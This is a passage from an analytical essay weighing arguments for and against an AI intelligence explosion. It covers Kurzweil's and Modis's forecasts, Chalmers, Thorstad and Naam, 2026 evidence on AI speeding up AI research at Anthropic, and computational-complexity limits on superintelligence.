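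Growth has already passed some of the other limits he predicted. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow less than eightfold before leveling off. Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022 has 80 billion, about 26 times as many as the Intel processor he used as his latest example, although it is a different kind of chip. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% of people within ten years. By 2023 about two thirds of the world's population was online.

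Chaining plausibly explains these misses. Chip makers found new manufacturing methods, and cheap smartphones brought in people who had never owned a computer. Even American oil output, which Modis uses as a textbook S-curve, rose again because of fracking and passed its 1970 annual peak in 2018. New curves do start, but each one depended on a particular invention that might not have come.

Kurzweil and Modis also drew opposite conclusions from the same history. Kurzweil's 2005 book has charts of major events, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, with shorter and shorter gaps between them. One chart uses 28 milestones that Modis had compiled. Modis assumes that these milestones are equally important, and he defines importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. On these assumptions, a milestone brings twice as much change if the next one follows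 in half the time. An exponential fitted to these changes predicted the next two milestones in 2009 and 2015, and infinite change soon after 2021. The bell-shaped growth rate of an S-curve fitted slightly better and predicted those milestones in 2033 and 2078.

Modis later pointed out in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that the dates predicted by the exponential trend had passed without a milestone. Modis (2022) still expected the next two milestones around 2033 and 2078. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) counts AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023, ten years earlier than he had forecast. He now expects the next one around 2050 and thinks novelty may be near its peak.

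Modis's new list doesn't yet show a peak. The last three gaps between milestones are 46, 46 and 28 years, so the most recent is the shortest so far. By his definition, nobody can calculate how much change AI has brought until the next milestone arrives, and the peak depends on his forecast that it will arrive in about 2050. He also admits that the crowding of recent milestones may be an illusion, because people remember recent events better than distant ones. If so, Kurzweil's charts are undermined as well.

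### Kurzweil's record and his latest dates

Kurzweil's hardware forecasts have been good. In 2005 he expected supercomputers to match the brain by 2010 and personal computers by 2020. Japan's K computer passed 10^16 operations per second in 2011, at 64-bit precision, but personal computers still fell short of that in 2023, even at low precision. He was less accurate about which technology would come next. Nanotube circuits have not replaced silicon, and much of the recent growth came from running many calculations in parallel at lower precision.

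Kurzweil's record on what the hardware would make possible is mixed. In 2001 he expected computers to read and understand text on their own by the century's second decade, and then to read all the world's literature. Language models trained on a large part of the web arrived around 2020, so he was only slightly early. In 1999 he predicted that by 2029 an AI would pass a basic Turing test by convincing people in conversation that it was human. According to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, a review of his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he now says this forecast was too cautious, because an AI has to play dumb to seem human.

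Language models can pass for people in short text conversations, so the basic version of the forecast has held up well. However, the software came mostly from training neural networks on text, not from brain scans. Kurzweil had mentioned such training as one possibility but thought brain scans were the most promising route.

His biological and physical forecasts have been less accurate. In 2005 he said that within two decades researchers would understand in detail how every region of the brain works, but they don't. He also expected machines in the 2020s that could make almost any product from cheap raw materials by rearranging molecules, but no such machine existed by late 2026.

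At a 2003 conference, James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil said it would take five to ten, because researchers had already done it in mice by blocking a gene. That drug never reached the market. American regulators approved semaglutide for weight loss in 2021, but it works largely by reducing appetite. Watson may prove too cautious, but Kurzweil underestimated how long it would take to turn a result in mice into a treatment for people.

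Laboratory work isn't always slow. Kurzweil often points out that biochemists in 1990 had just spent a year reading one ten-thousandth of the human genome, yet the project finished in 2003 because sequencing machines, like computers, had improved exponentially. Engineers can automate and repeat DNA sequencing, but finding out whether a drug is safe means waiting to see what happens to patients.

Kurzweil has kept his main dates. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, reports his claim that AI will match every human ability by 2029. He expects the Singularity by 2045. He has described it as a billionfold increase in our effective intelligence, and in the 2024 book he says we will extend our minds "many millions-fold" by then. The New Republic also reports his prediction that this decade people will begin to reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which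 medicine adds more than a year of life for every year that passes. Even if the treatments arrived on time, confirming this prediction would take years of data on how long people live.

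## Whether AI progress will accelerate or meet diminishing returns

Kurzweil's equations assume that doubling computing power doubles the rate at which people learn to build better computers. Good's intelligence explosion similarly assumes that machines get better at designing machines faster than the design work gets harder. Most sceptics accept that AI will keep improving and help with its own development, but they expect each improvement to take more work than the last, so that progress stays steady or slows.

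### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers's 2010 paper turned Good's few sentences into an argument with three premises. In his notation, AI is machine intelligence at the human level or above, AI+ exceeds the most intelligent human, and AI++ is superintelligence:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise assumes that no war, ban or other defeater intervenes. Chalmers supports the first partly by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too. The second depends on whether engineers build AI with a method they can extend, such as machine learning, which they can improve by adding data, computing power or better algorithms. Reproduction also makes human-level minds, but parents cannot extend it to get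 a child more intelligent than anyone before. Today's leading systems all come from extendible methods, so the second premise looks fairly safe.

The explosion comes from the third premise, which Chalmers bases on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine can design a successor 10% more capable than itself, 73 generations give a thousandfold gain. Chalmers thought 10% was probably too cautious. He wrote that the difference between Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet only Turing's designs led to anything important, namely the computer.

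In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad finds Chalmers's example of Turing a very thin defense of a claim about every future generation of machines. He points out that Turing worked at the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The example also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer.

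Both objections seem right. They leave the proportionality thesis with little support, but they don't show that it is false. The thesis also doesn't have to hold forever. If it held for only 30 generations, with a 10% gain in each, the last machine would be about 17 times as capable as the first.

### The dispute as an equation

A simple equation captures most of the disagreement:

dA/dt = cA^r

A is the capability of the best AI system, t is time in years, and c sets the starting speed. The exponent r measures how strongly existing capability speeds up further progress. If r is 1, a system twice as capable improves twice as fast, which is roughly Chalmers's thesis. If r is 0.5, a system has to become four times as capable before it improves twice as fast.

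If A starts at 1 and c is 0.5 a year, the solutions are (1 + t/4)² for r = 0.5, e^(t/2) for r = 1, and 1/(1 − t/4)² for r = 1.5.

| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |
| 8 | 9 | 54.6 | none |

After one year the three cases are so close that noisy data could not separate them, but by the fourth year A has become infinite in the r = 1.5 case. The percentage growth rate, cA^(r − 1), shows the difference earlier. It starts at 50% a year in all three cases. With r = 0.5 it falls to 25% by the fourth year, with r = 1 it stays at 50%, and with r = 1.5 it reaches 200% by the third year. Diminishing returns in this sense still allow a great deal of progress, since the absolute gain per year keeps rising when r = 0.5.

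No real system could follow the r = 1.5 column to the end. Each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so the doublings would soon take less time than making a chip, and eventually less time than a signal takes to cross a chip. Energy and matter are also finite, which is why Kurzweil rejected his own runaway equation. At some point, either r has to fall below 1 or the equation has to stop applying.

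World population once followed a hyperbolic curve of this kind. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted historical figures with an equation in which growth was proportional to roughly the square of the population. It predicted an infinite population on 13 November 2026. About 8.3 billion people were alive on that date. Growth had peaked in the 1960s at just over 2% a year and is now below 1%. The equation had described many centuries reasonably well, but it failed within about a decade of publication. Population still more than doubled after 1960, so large changes can happen even when a hyperbolic curve fails.

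The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* suggests what might determine r. Bostrom calculates the rate of improvement by dividing the design effort put into AI by what he calls recalcitrance, the effort needed for one more unit of improvement. If effort is proportional to A, then r is 1 when recalcitrance is constant and 0.5 when it rises with the square root of A. Bostrom also considered recalcitrance that falls as 1/A, which makes r equal to 2. In the version of this case that Thorstad describes, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

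Bostrom considered that recalcitrance, a system's resistance to improvement, might fall because computers had doubled in power about every 18 months under a roughly constant design effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, and that making chips faster is not the same as making machines more intelligent.

### The complexity brake

Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published their objection to Kurzweil in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. They argued that fast hardware would not be enough without software to match. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes their argument as giving three ways to get that software: understand the brain in scientific detail, duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought that science would have to accelerate massively to reach a detailed understanding of the brain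 by 2045.

They expected the "complexity brake" instead. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their reason, which was that researchers find more variation in the brain the closer they look. In terms of the equation, they were claiming that r is well below 1 for brain science. They were also doubtful about building AI from scratch, because the AI programs of the time did well only at narrow tasks and failed when anything unusual came up.

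Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a few days later. He repeated his argument from the small size of the genome, and said that Allen and Greaves wrongly treated every circuit in the brain as a separate design. To show that software also improves quickly, he cited a production-planning problem studied by the mathematician Martin Grötschel. It would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold improvement. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

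The planning example is strong evidence that software doesn't have to lag behind hardware, since the algorithms alone doubled in speed about once a year. But it covers only one problem, and researchers already knew what counted as a correct answer. It also provides little evidence about r, because the number of people working on such algorithms may have been growing too.

Allen and Greaves were largely right about neuroscience but overestimated how much its slow progress would hold back AI, because the builders of language models worked from scratch instead of copying the brain. Forecasters in 2011 had no good way to know that this approach was viable.

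### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, who created a widely used neural network library, made a broader objection in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that no brain is intelligent on its own, because a human mind works through a human body and depends on language, books, tools and other people. He asked whether a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. Someone who grew up with no human contact would not invent calculus. Chollet added that most people with exceptionally high IQs lead ordinary lives, which suggests that circumstances often limit achievement more than brainpower does.

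If Chollet is right, something else will soon limit a machine that improves only its own thinking. He thought we could already see this in science, where researchers use their discoveries to make better instruments and computers. The number of scientists has grown exponentially, but in his judgment progress has been roughly linear.

Surroundings can't be the whole explanation. Around 1950 the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki at home as if she were a child, and she learned to say about four words. A human baby in the same house would have been talking in sentences by age three, so the difference between the two brains mattered a great deal.

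Chollet's argument is also weaker against language models than against a brain in an empty room. A language model learns from a large part of what people have written, and thousands of copies can work together, so it has some of the surroundings that the isolated brain lacks. But if improving it requires the results of experiments that no one has run, its developers have to wait for those results. In the equation, such delays would appear as a c that doesn't grow or an r that falls as AI gets better.

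### Thorstad's five reasons

Thorstad is willing to grant that machines might reach human intelligence. He objects to the further claim that a long period of accelerating growth will then leave machines as far above people as people are above mice. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs correspondingly strong evidence, and that without it we should consider the claim very unlikely.

That standard is fair for the full claim but too strict for a more limited one. Three doublings in quick succession would be far less extraordinary than a thousandfold gain but could still change science a great deal.

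His second reason is that research gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. Drug companies got more than 40 approved drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. The chip industry had to make up for an 18-fold fall in research productivity to keep Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same decline because the problems themselves get harder, no matter who works on them.

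The chip figures still allow for accelerating progress. Over those 43 years, doubling every two years multiplied the number of transistors on a chip by about three million, and sustaining that pace required an 18-fold rise in research effort. If AI systems did the research and more transistors let companies run more of them, the three-million-fold gain would need to produce only 18 times as much useful research to maintain the pace, and any more than that would make progress accelerate.

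Computers helped chip engineers throughout this period but did not stop the engineers' productivity from falling. Replacing the engineers with programs might have a different effect, because a company can copy a program but not an engineer. It is hard to predict how much useful research the extra copies would do.

Thorstad's third reason is that bottlenecks limit how much a process can speed up. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the other tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. AI development includes steps such as building power plants and chip factories, and no one can make all of them thousands of times faster overnight. This is a strong argument against an intelligence explosion within days, but a weaker one against an explosion that takes years, because a tenfold speedup would still be an enormous change and engineers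 tend to work hardest on whatever is holding them up.

Physical limits are the fourth reason. Transistors were already about ten atoms wide, chips overheat if too much energy runs through them, and new factories cost billions of dollars. Each will eventually slow growth, but none seems to set a limit near human intelligence, since the human brain runs on about 20 watts and a large AI data center uses hundreds of millions of watts.

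Thorstad's last reason, which the chip calculation depends on, is that he thinks intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Neil Thompson and colleagues studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, and found that exponential growth in computing power had produced only linear gains in performance in each. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

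Whether growth in intelligence looks linear or exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess, a lead of 400 Elo points means that the stronger player should score about ten times as much as the weaker one, and a lead of 800 means about a hundred times as much, so steady gains in Elo are exponential gains in the odds of winning. Thorstad asks his opponents for a measure of intelligence on which growth has been exponential, and they can supply one by changing the scale. That doesn't settle the argument in their favor, because the growth of "intelligence" has no definite rate until someone defines a unit for it.

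The useful measure for an intelligence explosion is research output, specifically how much more AI research gets done as AI improves. Chess ratings and transistor counts don't measure this, and in 2022 there was very little evidence about it.

### Naam's successor calculation

In 2014, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam tried to calculate whether AI progress would accelerate. He thought that designing a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard. Suppose the difficulty rises as the square of the intelligence, and a team of people builds an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team. If the team's intelligence is 1, the AI's is 2, and it can do two units of design work. Designing a mind of intelligence N takes N² units, so the best mind the AI can design has an intelligence of √2, or about 1.41. That is about 70% of the AI's own intelligence, so the AI cannot design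 a mind smarter than itself.

Naam's calculation has a flaw. By the same rule, a team with an intelligence of 1 could only have designed a mind of intelligence 1, but he assumes that it designed one of intelligence 2. Under the square law, that design takes four units of work, so the team must have had four times the resources he allows the AI, whether time, money or computers.

If the AI gets the same resources as the team did, it can do 2 × 4 = 8 units of work and design a successor of intelligence √8, or 2.83, which is 41% better than itself rather than 30% worse. Later generations reach 3.36, 3.67 and 3.83, and approach a limit of 4, which is twice the intelligence of the first AI and four times that of the team. There is still no explosion, so Naam's conclusion mostly holds after this correction.

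The assumption of fixed resources is also questionable, because AI companies keep buying more chips. If each generation has twice the resources of the one before, starting with eight units for the first AI, the square law gives intelligences of 2, 4, 8 and 16. Intelligence then doubles with every generation, but only for as long as resources keep doubling too.

Naam's AI also designs each successor from scratch, whereas engineers normally start from the existing system and do only the additional work. If the AI did the same, the next small improvement under the square law would take work proportional to N. The AI's speed is also proportional to N, so intelligence would rise by the same amount every year, and r would be 0. If difficulty rises as N to the power p, the same reasoning gives r = 2 − p. An explosion needs p to be less than 1, so that a mind twice as intelligent takes less than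 twice as much total work.

Naam did not measure the exponent p, which depends on the unit of intelligence. For transistor counts, the effort needed for each doubling grew far more slowly than his rule would predict. Under a square law, multiplying the count by three million would have made the next doubling take about nine trillion times as much effort, but it actually took 18 times as much.

### AI's effect on AI research in 2026

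Until recently, AI did so little AI research that people debating this question had to rely on comparisons with chips, drugs and chess. By 2026 there was more direct evidence, most of it from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, tracks how much of the company's AI research Claude does. According to the index, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August, under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The index also doesn't measure how fast the work gets done. Even if Claude does a large share, it may save little time if people have to spend hours checking its work.

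In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, calculated that this implies each researcher gets more than twice as much done. He assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old code, which is a strong assumption for AI-written code, and he notes that others at METR disagree with him.

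Experiments outside the companies give smaller and less certain figures. METR randomly decided which tasks experienced open-source programmers could use AI for. In early 2025, the programmers took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. In a later study, METR (2026) found programmers from the first study took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited programmers took 4% less. Both later intervals include no effect. METR believes the true speed-up may be much larger, because the programmers and tasks that gained most from AI were often missing from the experiment.

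People are poor judges of their own speed-up. In the first METR study, programmers believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticized the sample size, framing and coarse questions of a survey that Anthropic had used in a report on the risks of automated research. By October, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These figures came partly from informal Slack polls, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

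Even if the employees were right, the company would not be moving 12 times as fast. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and does not speed up the other half, the whole job goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Thorstad's bottlenecks could explain most of the gap between the speedup employees feel and the speedup the company achieves.

The most detailed evidence about Anthropic as a whole is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

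METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many AI tests into one scale. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all the evidence it had seen, METR estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

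The estimate depends a good deal on the choice of data. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not yet released. METR warned that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.

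METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this estimate very uncertain. It was confident that training runs had not started growing faster than before, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, but it thought other causes had also contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Researchers at Anthropic mostly used AI as an assistant. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, though people at Anthropic saw signs that this might change soon.

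Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but said that a full account would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes critics who doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. One member of METR's team also declined a job offer from Anthropic.

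METR publicly contradicted Anthropic on one point, how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same report, Anthropic put its best estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and told readers that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

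| Finding | Who produced it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude leads 26% of research | Anthropic | Ratings by its own models |
| 8 times as much merged code | Anthropic | Company records |
| About 12 times as productive | Anthropic employees | Informal self-reports |
| Progress 1.7 times as fast | Anthropic | Test scores of released models |
| Progress 1.9 times as fast | METR | Anthropic's scores, including unreleased models |
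| Progress 1.4 times as fast | METR | Scores of models from all developers |
| Tasks take 18% less time | METR | Randomized experiment, interval includes zero |

The experiment is the only one of these that needed nothing from an AI company, but it tested ordinary programming with older models. METR made its estimate of 1.9 independently, but used scores that Anthropic supplied. Some agreement among the other figures is unsurprising, since most of them describe the same company and some of the same models.

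### The forecasts after METR's report

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions within a week. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive model.

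All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The term means roughly that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They got July or September 2027 by extending the recent rise in AI's research judgment as a straight line, late 2027 by extending Anthropic's automation figures, and mid-2028 by extending the employees' own estimates. When they kept only the runs of their main model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, the median prediction was February 2027. It moved later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May.

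Most of these methods extend a short trend, and several depend on the same redacted report. The group's earlier record is mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they raised this estimate to about 75% in July. By November they thought the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Progress can be behind schedule even while the feedback that drives it is ahead.

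The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts METR's findings and takes the risk of an intelligence explosion very seriously, but he is more cautious about the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting to a few points on a graph.

### What would show r above or below 1

Progress can double in speed even when r is not greater than 1. In the worked example with r = 0.5, returns are diminishing, but capability still quadruples in four years, and its gain per year doubles from 0.5 to 1.

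The conclusion depends on what a point on the capabilities index represents. If each point is a fixed percentage gain in capability, steady growth in points is exponential growth in capability, and a faster rise in points means the percentage growth rate has increased, as r above 1 would predict. If each point is a fixed amount of capability, METR's result is consistent with r = 0.5. No one has established which reading is closer to the truth.

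An increase in c would also speed up progress without feedback. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well straight lines, hyperbolic curves and other shapes predicted held-back scores. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, appear to have caused it. People invented that method, and a single invention can speed up progress for a while without making the next one easier.

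Even help from AI could be a one-time gain. Suppose AI takes over all the programming at a company and makes research twice as fast, but running large experiments on a limited number of chips then takes up most of the time. Better AI would add little after that, and progress would continue at the new speed or begin to slow. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment, and it was not confident in this conclusion.

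The best evidence for r above 1 would be several consecutive doublings in measured research output, each faster than the last, while the number of chips and researchers grew no faster than before. If Claude's share of the research rose from 26% to 60% but progress stayed at about twice its old speed, that would suggest a bottleneck and an r below 1. So would needing a larger budget each time to make the same size of gain.

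A company could also test the feedback directly. It could give similar research teams the same chips and deadline, let some use last year's model and others the newest, and have judges grade the results without knowing which model each team used. If a much better model made hardly any difference, something else in the process would be limiting the research. Repeating the test with each new model would show whether the benefit was growing or shrinking.

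## Whether superintelligence could overcome computational hardness

Even if AI improved itself until it far exceeded every human researcher, it would still have to reason on physical computers, and for some questions the computation required doubles with each additional unknown. Of the four obstacles to inference, too much computation is the one that more computing power directly addresses, so the case for superintelligence should be strongest here.

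### Easy to check, hard to find

Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input, n. Growth is polynomial if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2^n, which grows exponentially, is about 1.3 × 10^30.

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm always answers in polynomial time. The class NP contains those where a "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku, which can be painful to solve but takes seconds to check. Another example is the travelling-salesman problem, which asks whether a round trip through a list of cities fits within a given distance. Anyone can check a proposed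 route by adding up its distances. But as Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* points out, failing to find a short enough route doesn't prove that none exists.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would supply one for every problem in NP. The travelling-salesman problem and thousands of others are NP-hard. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them, and nobody has proved that none exists. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, but Michael Sipser, who spent years on the question, says "There's no road map" in Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023).

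If P and NP are different, a superintelligence could not invent a polynomial-time algorithm that solves every case of an NP-hard problem, because none exists. If they are equal, polynomial-time algorithms exist for NP-complete problems but might be too slow to use. For example, an algorithm that takes n^100 steps is polynomial, but it needs 10^100 steps when n = 10.

### Why Bayes' rule can take too long

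Working out who wrote an unsigned letter from its spelling takes a few lines of arithmetic, but a medical diagnosis may involve hundreds of diseases, symptoms and test results that affect one another. Researchers often represent such a problem as a Bayesian network, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects and a table of probabilities for each variable. Inference means calculating the probability of one variable, such as a disease, given the observed values of others.

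Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in general Bayesian networks is NP-hard. He started from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of some yes-or-no variables meets every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Cooper's network has a fair coin for each variable, a node for each condition, and a final node that is true when every condition holds. The probability that the final node is true is the share of settings that meet every condition.

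With three true-or-false variables and the conditions "A or B or C" and "not A or not B or C", each condition rules out a different one of the eight settings, so the probability that a random setting satisfies both is 6/8. Anyone who could quickly calculate this probability for every network that encodes such conditions could tell whether it was zero, and could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

An approximate answer would often be enough, but Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximation is NP-hard too. A program that always answers 50% is never wrong by more than 50 percentage points, and guaranteeing any smaller margin is NP-hard. The difficulty comes from the evidence. Without any, a program can simulate the network thousands of times and count how often the disease appears. When there is evidence, the program has to discard every simulated case that doesn't match it, and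 if only one case in 2^100 matches, it will almost certainly have none left.

Both theorems are about the general problem of inference, where the network can have any shape. If the arrows form a simple tree, exact inference takes time roughly proportional to the number of variables. So if P and NP are different, no mind can apply Bayes' rule quickly to every question, but a superintelligence may still be able to apply it quickly to the questions it cares about.

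### Brute force and the one-kilogram computer

Checking every setting of n yes-or-no variables takes 2^n steps. Ten billion is about 2^33, so a computer ten billion times as powerful can handle about 33 more variables in the same time. Kurzweil expected an improvement of that size between 2023 and 2049, which would extend an exhaustive search from 80 variables to 113.

Physics limits how much computation a superintelligence could do. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the maximum speed of a one-kilogram computer. Quantum mechanics limits a computer to 2E/πħ operations per second, where E is its energy and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If all the mass becomes usable energy, E = mc² gives about 9 × 10^16 joules, and the limit is about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. Such a machine would resemble a small fireball. Running for the age of the universe, about 4.4 × 10^17 seconds,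 it would perform about 2 × 10^68 operations, enough to check every setting of 227 binary variables at one operation per setting. Converting all the ordinary matter in the observable universe into such computers would raise the number of variables to about 400.

A better algorithm helps much more. The table shows how many variables Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could handle in the same time using algorithms whose number of steps grows at different rates.

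| Steps for n variables | Variables within reach |
|---|---|
| 2^n (try every setting) | 227 |
| 1.307^n (about the best proven method for 3-SAT before 2026) | about 590 |
| 2^√n (an illustration of slower growth) | about 51,500 |

Most researchers doubted that 3-SAT had any method like the one in the last row. They assumed that the work in the worst cases must grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an internal AI model had found an algorithm that refutes this hypothesis. The algorithms count the solutions as well as deciding whether one exists, and inference in Cooper's network requires that count.

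Researchers have partly checked these claims. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that OpenAI's proof passed a computer check with a slightly weaker time bound than its paper claims, though that bound still refutes the hypothesis. Two of the hypothesis's proposers, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, are organizing an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT. According to Eurasia Review, the organizers have made clear that their participation doesn't certify the proof, and a preprint of 25 November by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass gives another argument against the hypothesis. Even if these results hold up, the new algorithms still take longer than polynomial time, and nobody has shown that they beat existing software on real problems.

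### Naam's argument from chemistry

In 2014 Ramez Naam used this kind of growth to argue against a sudden leap to superintelligence. His main example was computational chemistry. Chemists have been simulating molecules since the 1950s, and a dollar now buys trillions of times more computing power than it did then, but the simulations are still hard. Even with the fastest and least accurate methods, the work grows as the square of the molecule's size.

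If a simulation method's work grows as the square of a molecule's size, a trillionfold increase in computing power allows molecules a million times larger. The work for coupled cluster, a standard high-accuracy method, grows as the seventh power, so the same increase allows molecules only about 52 times larger. If the work doubles with every added particle, the increase allows only about 40 more particles. Ramez Naam listed exact quantum simulation, the travelling-salesman problem and some kinds of protein folding as exponential problems, and he thought designing a more intelligent mind could be one too.

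In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen lays out the premises of the argument that computational complexity limits AI, and he rejects every premise its conclusion depends on. The first is that most tasks an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or worse. Gwern replies that proofs of hardness usually concern exact answers in the worst case. Practical tasks are often easier, and an agent can accept a good approximation, use randomness, or change the task. For example, a warehouse owner whose robots navigate badly can paint lines on the floor for them to follow.

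Naam's argument also depends on hard problems being solvable only when they are small. Records for the travelling-salesman problem are good evidence against this. Researchers have found a route through 85,900 cities and proved that it is the shortest. By 2007, they also had a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length.

An earlier record shows how much of the difficulty lies in proving that a route is the shortest. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden. The number of possible routes has about 99,000 digits. Three months later, researchers had proved that no route could be even 0.01 percent shorter, and a delivery company would have gained nothing from further proof. It took them until May 2004, and the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer, to prove that Helsgaun's route was the shortest,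 according to Eurasia Review.

The argument's next premise is that the best agent will solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. Gwern points out that complexity theory ignores constant factors, and better code, special chips and bigger budgets can speed up a calculation by thousands or millions of times. This reply is strong when the work grows polynomially but weak when it grows exponentially, because even a millionfold speed-up lets an exhaustive search handle only 20 more variables.

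Finally, Naam's argument requires that slightly better solutions bring only slightly greater rewards, and that these rewards stay small over time. Gwern argues that small advantages on individual tasks can have large effects, that they can compound, and that there can be many copies of an AI. If contracts go to the lowest bidder, a shipping company with costs 1% below everyone else's might win all of them. If two investors start with the same amount and one earns 1% more each month, that investor will have about 3.3 times as much as the other after ten years.

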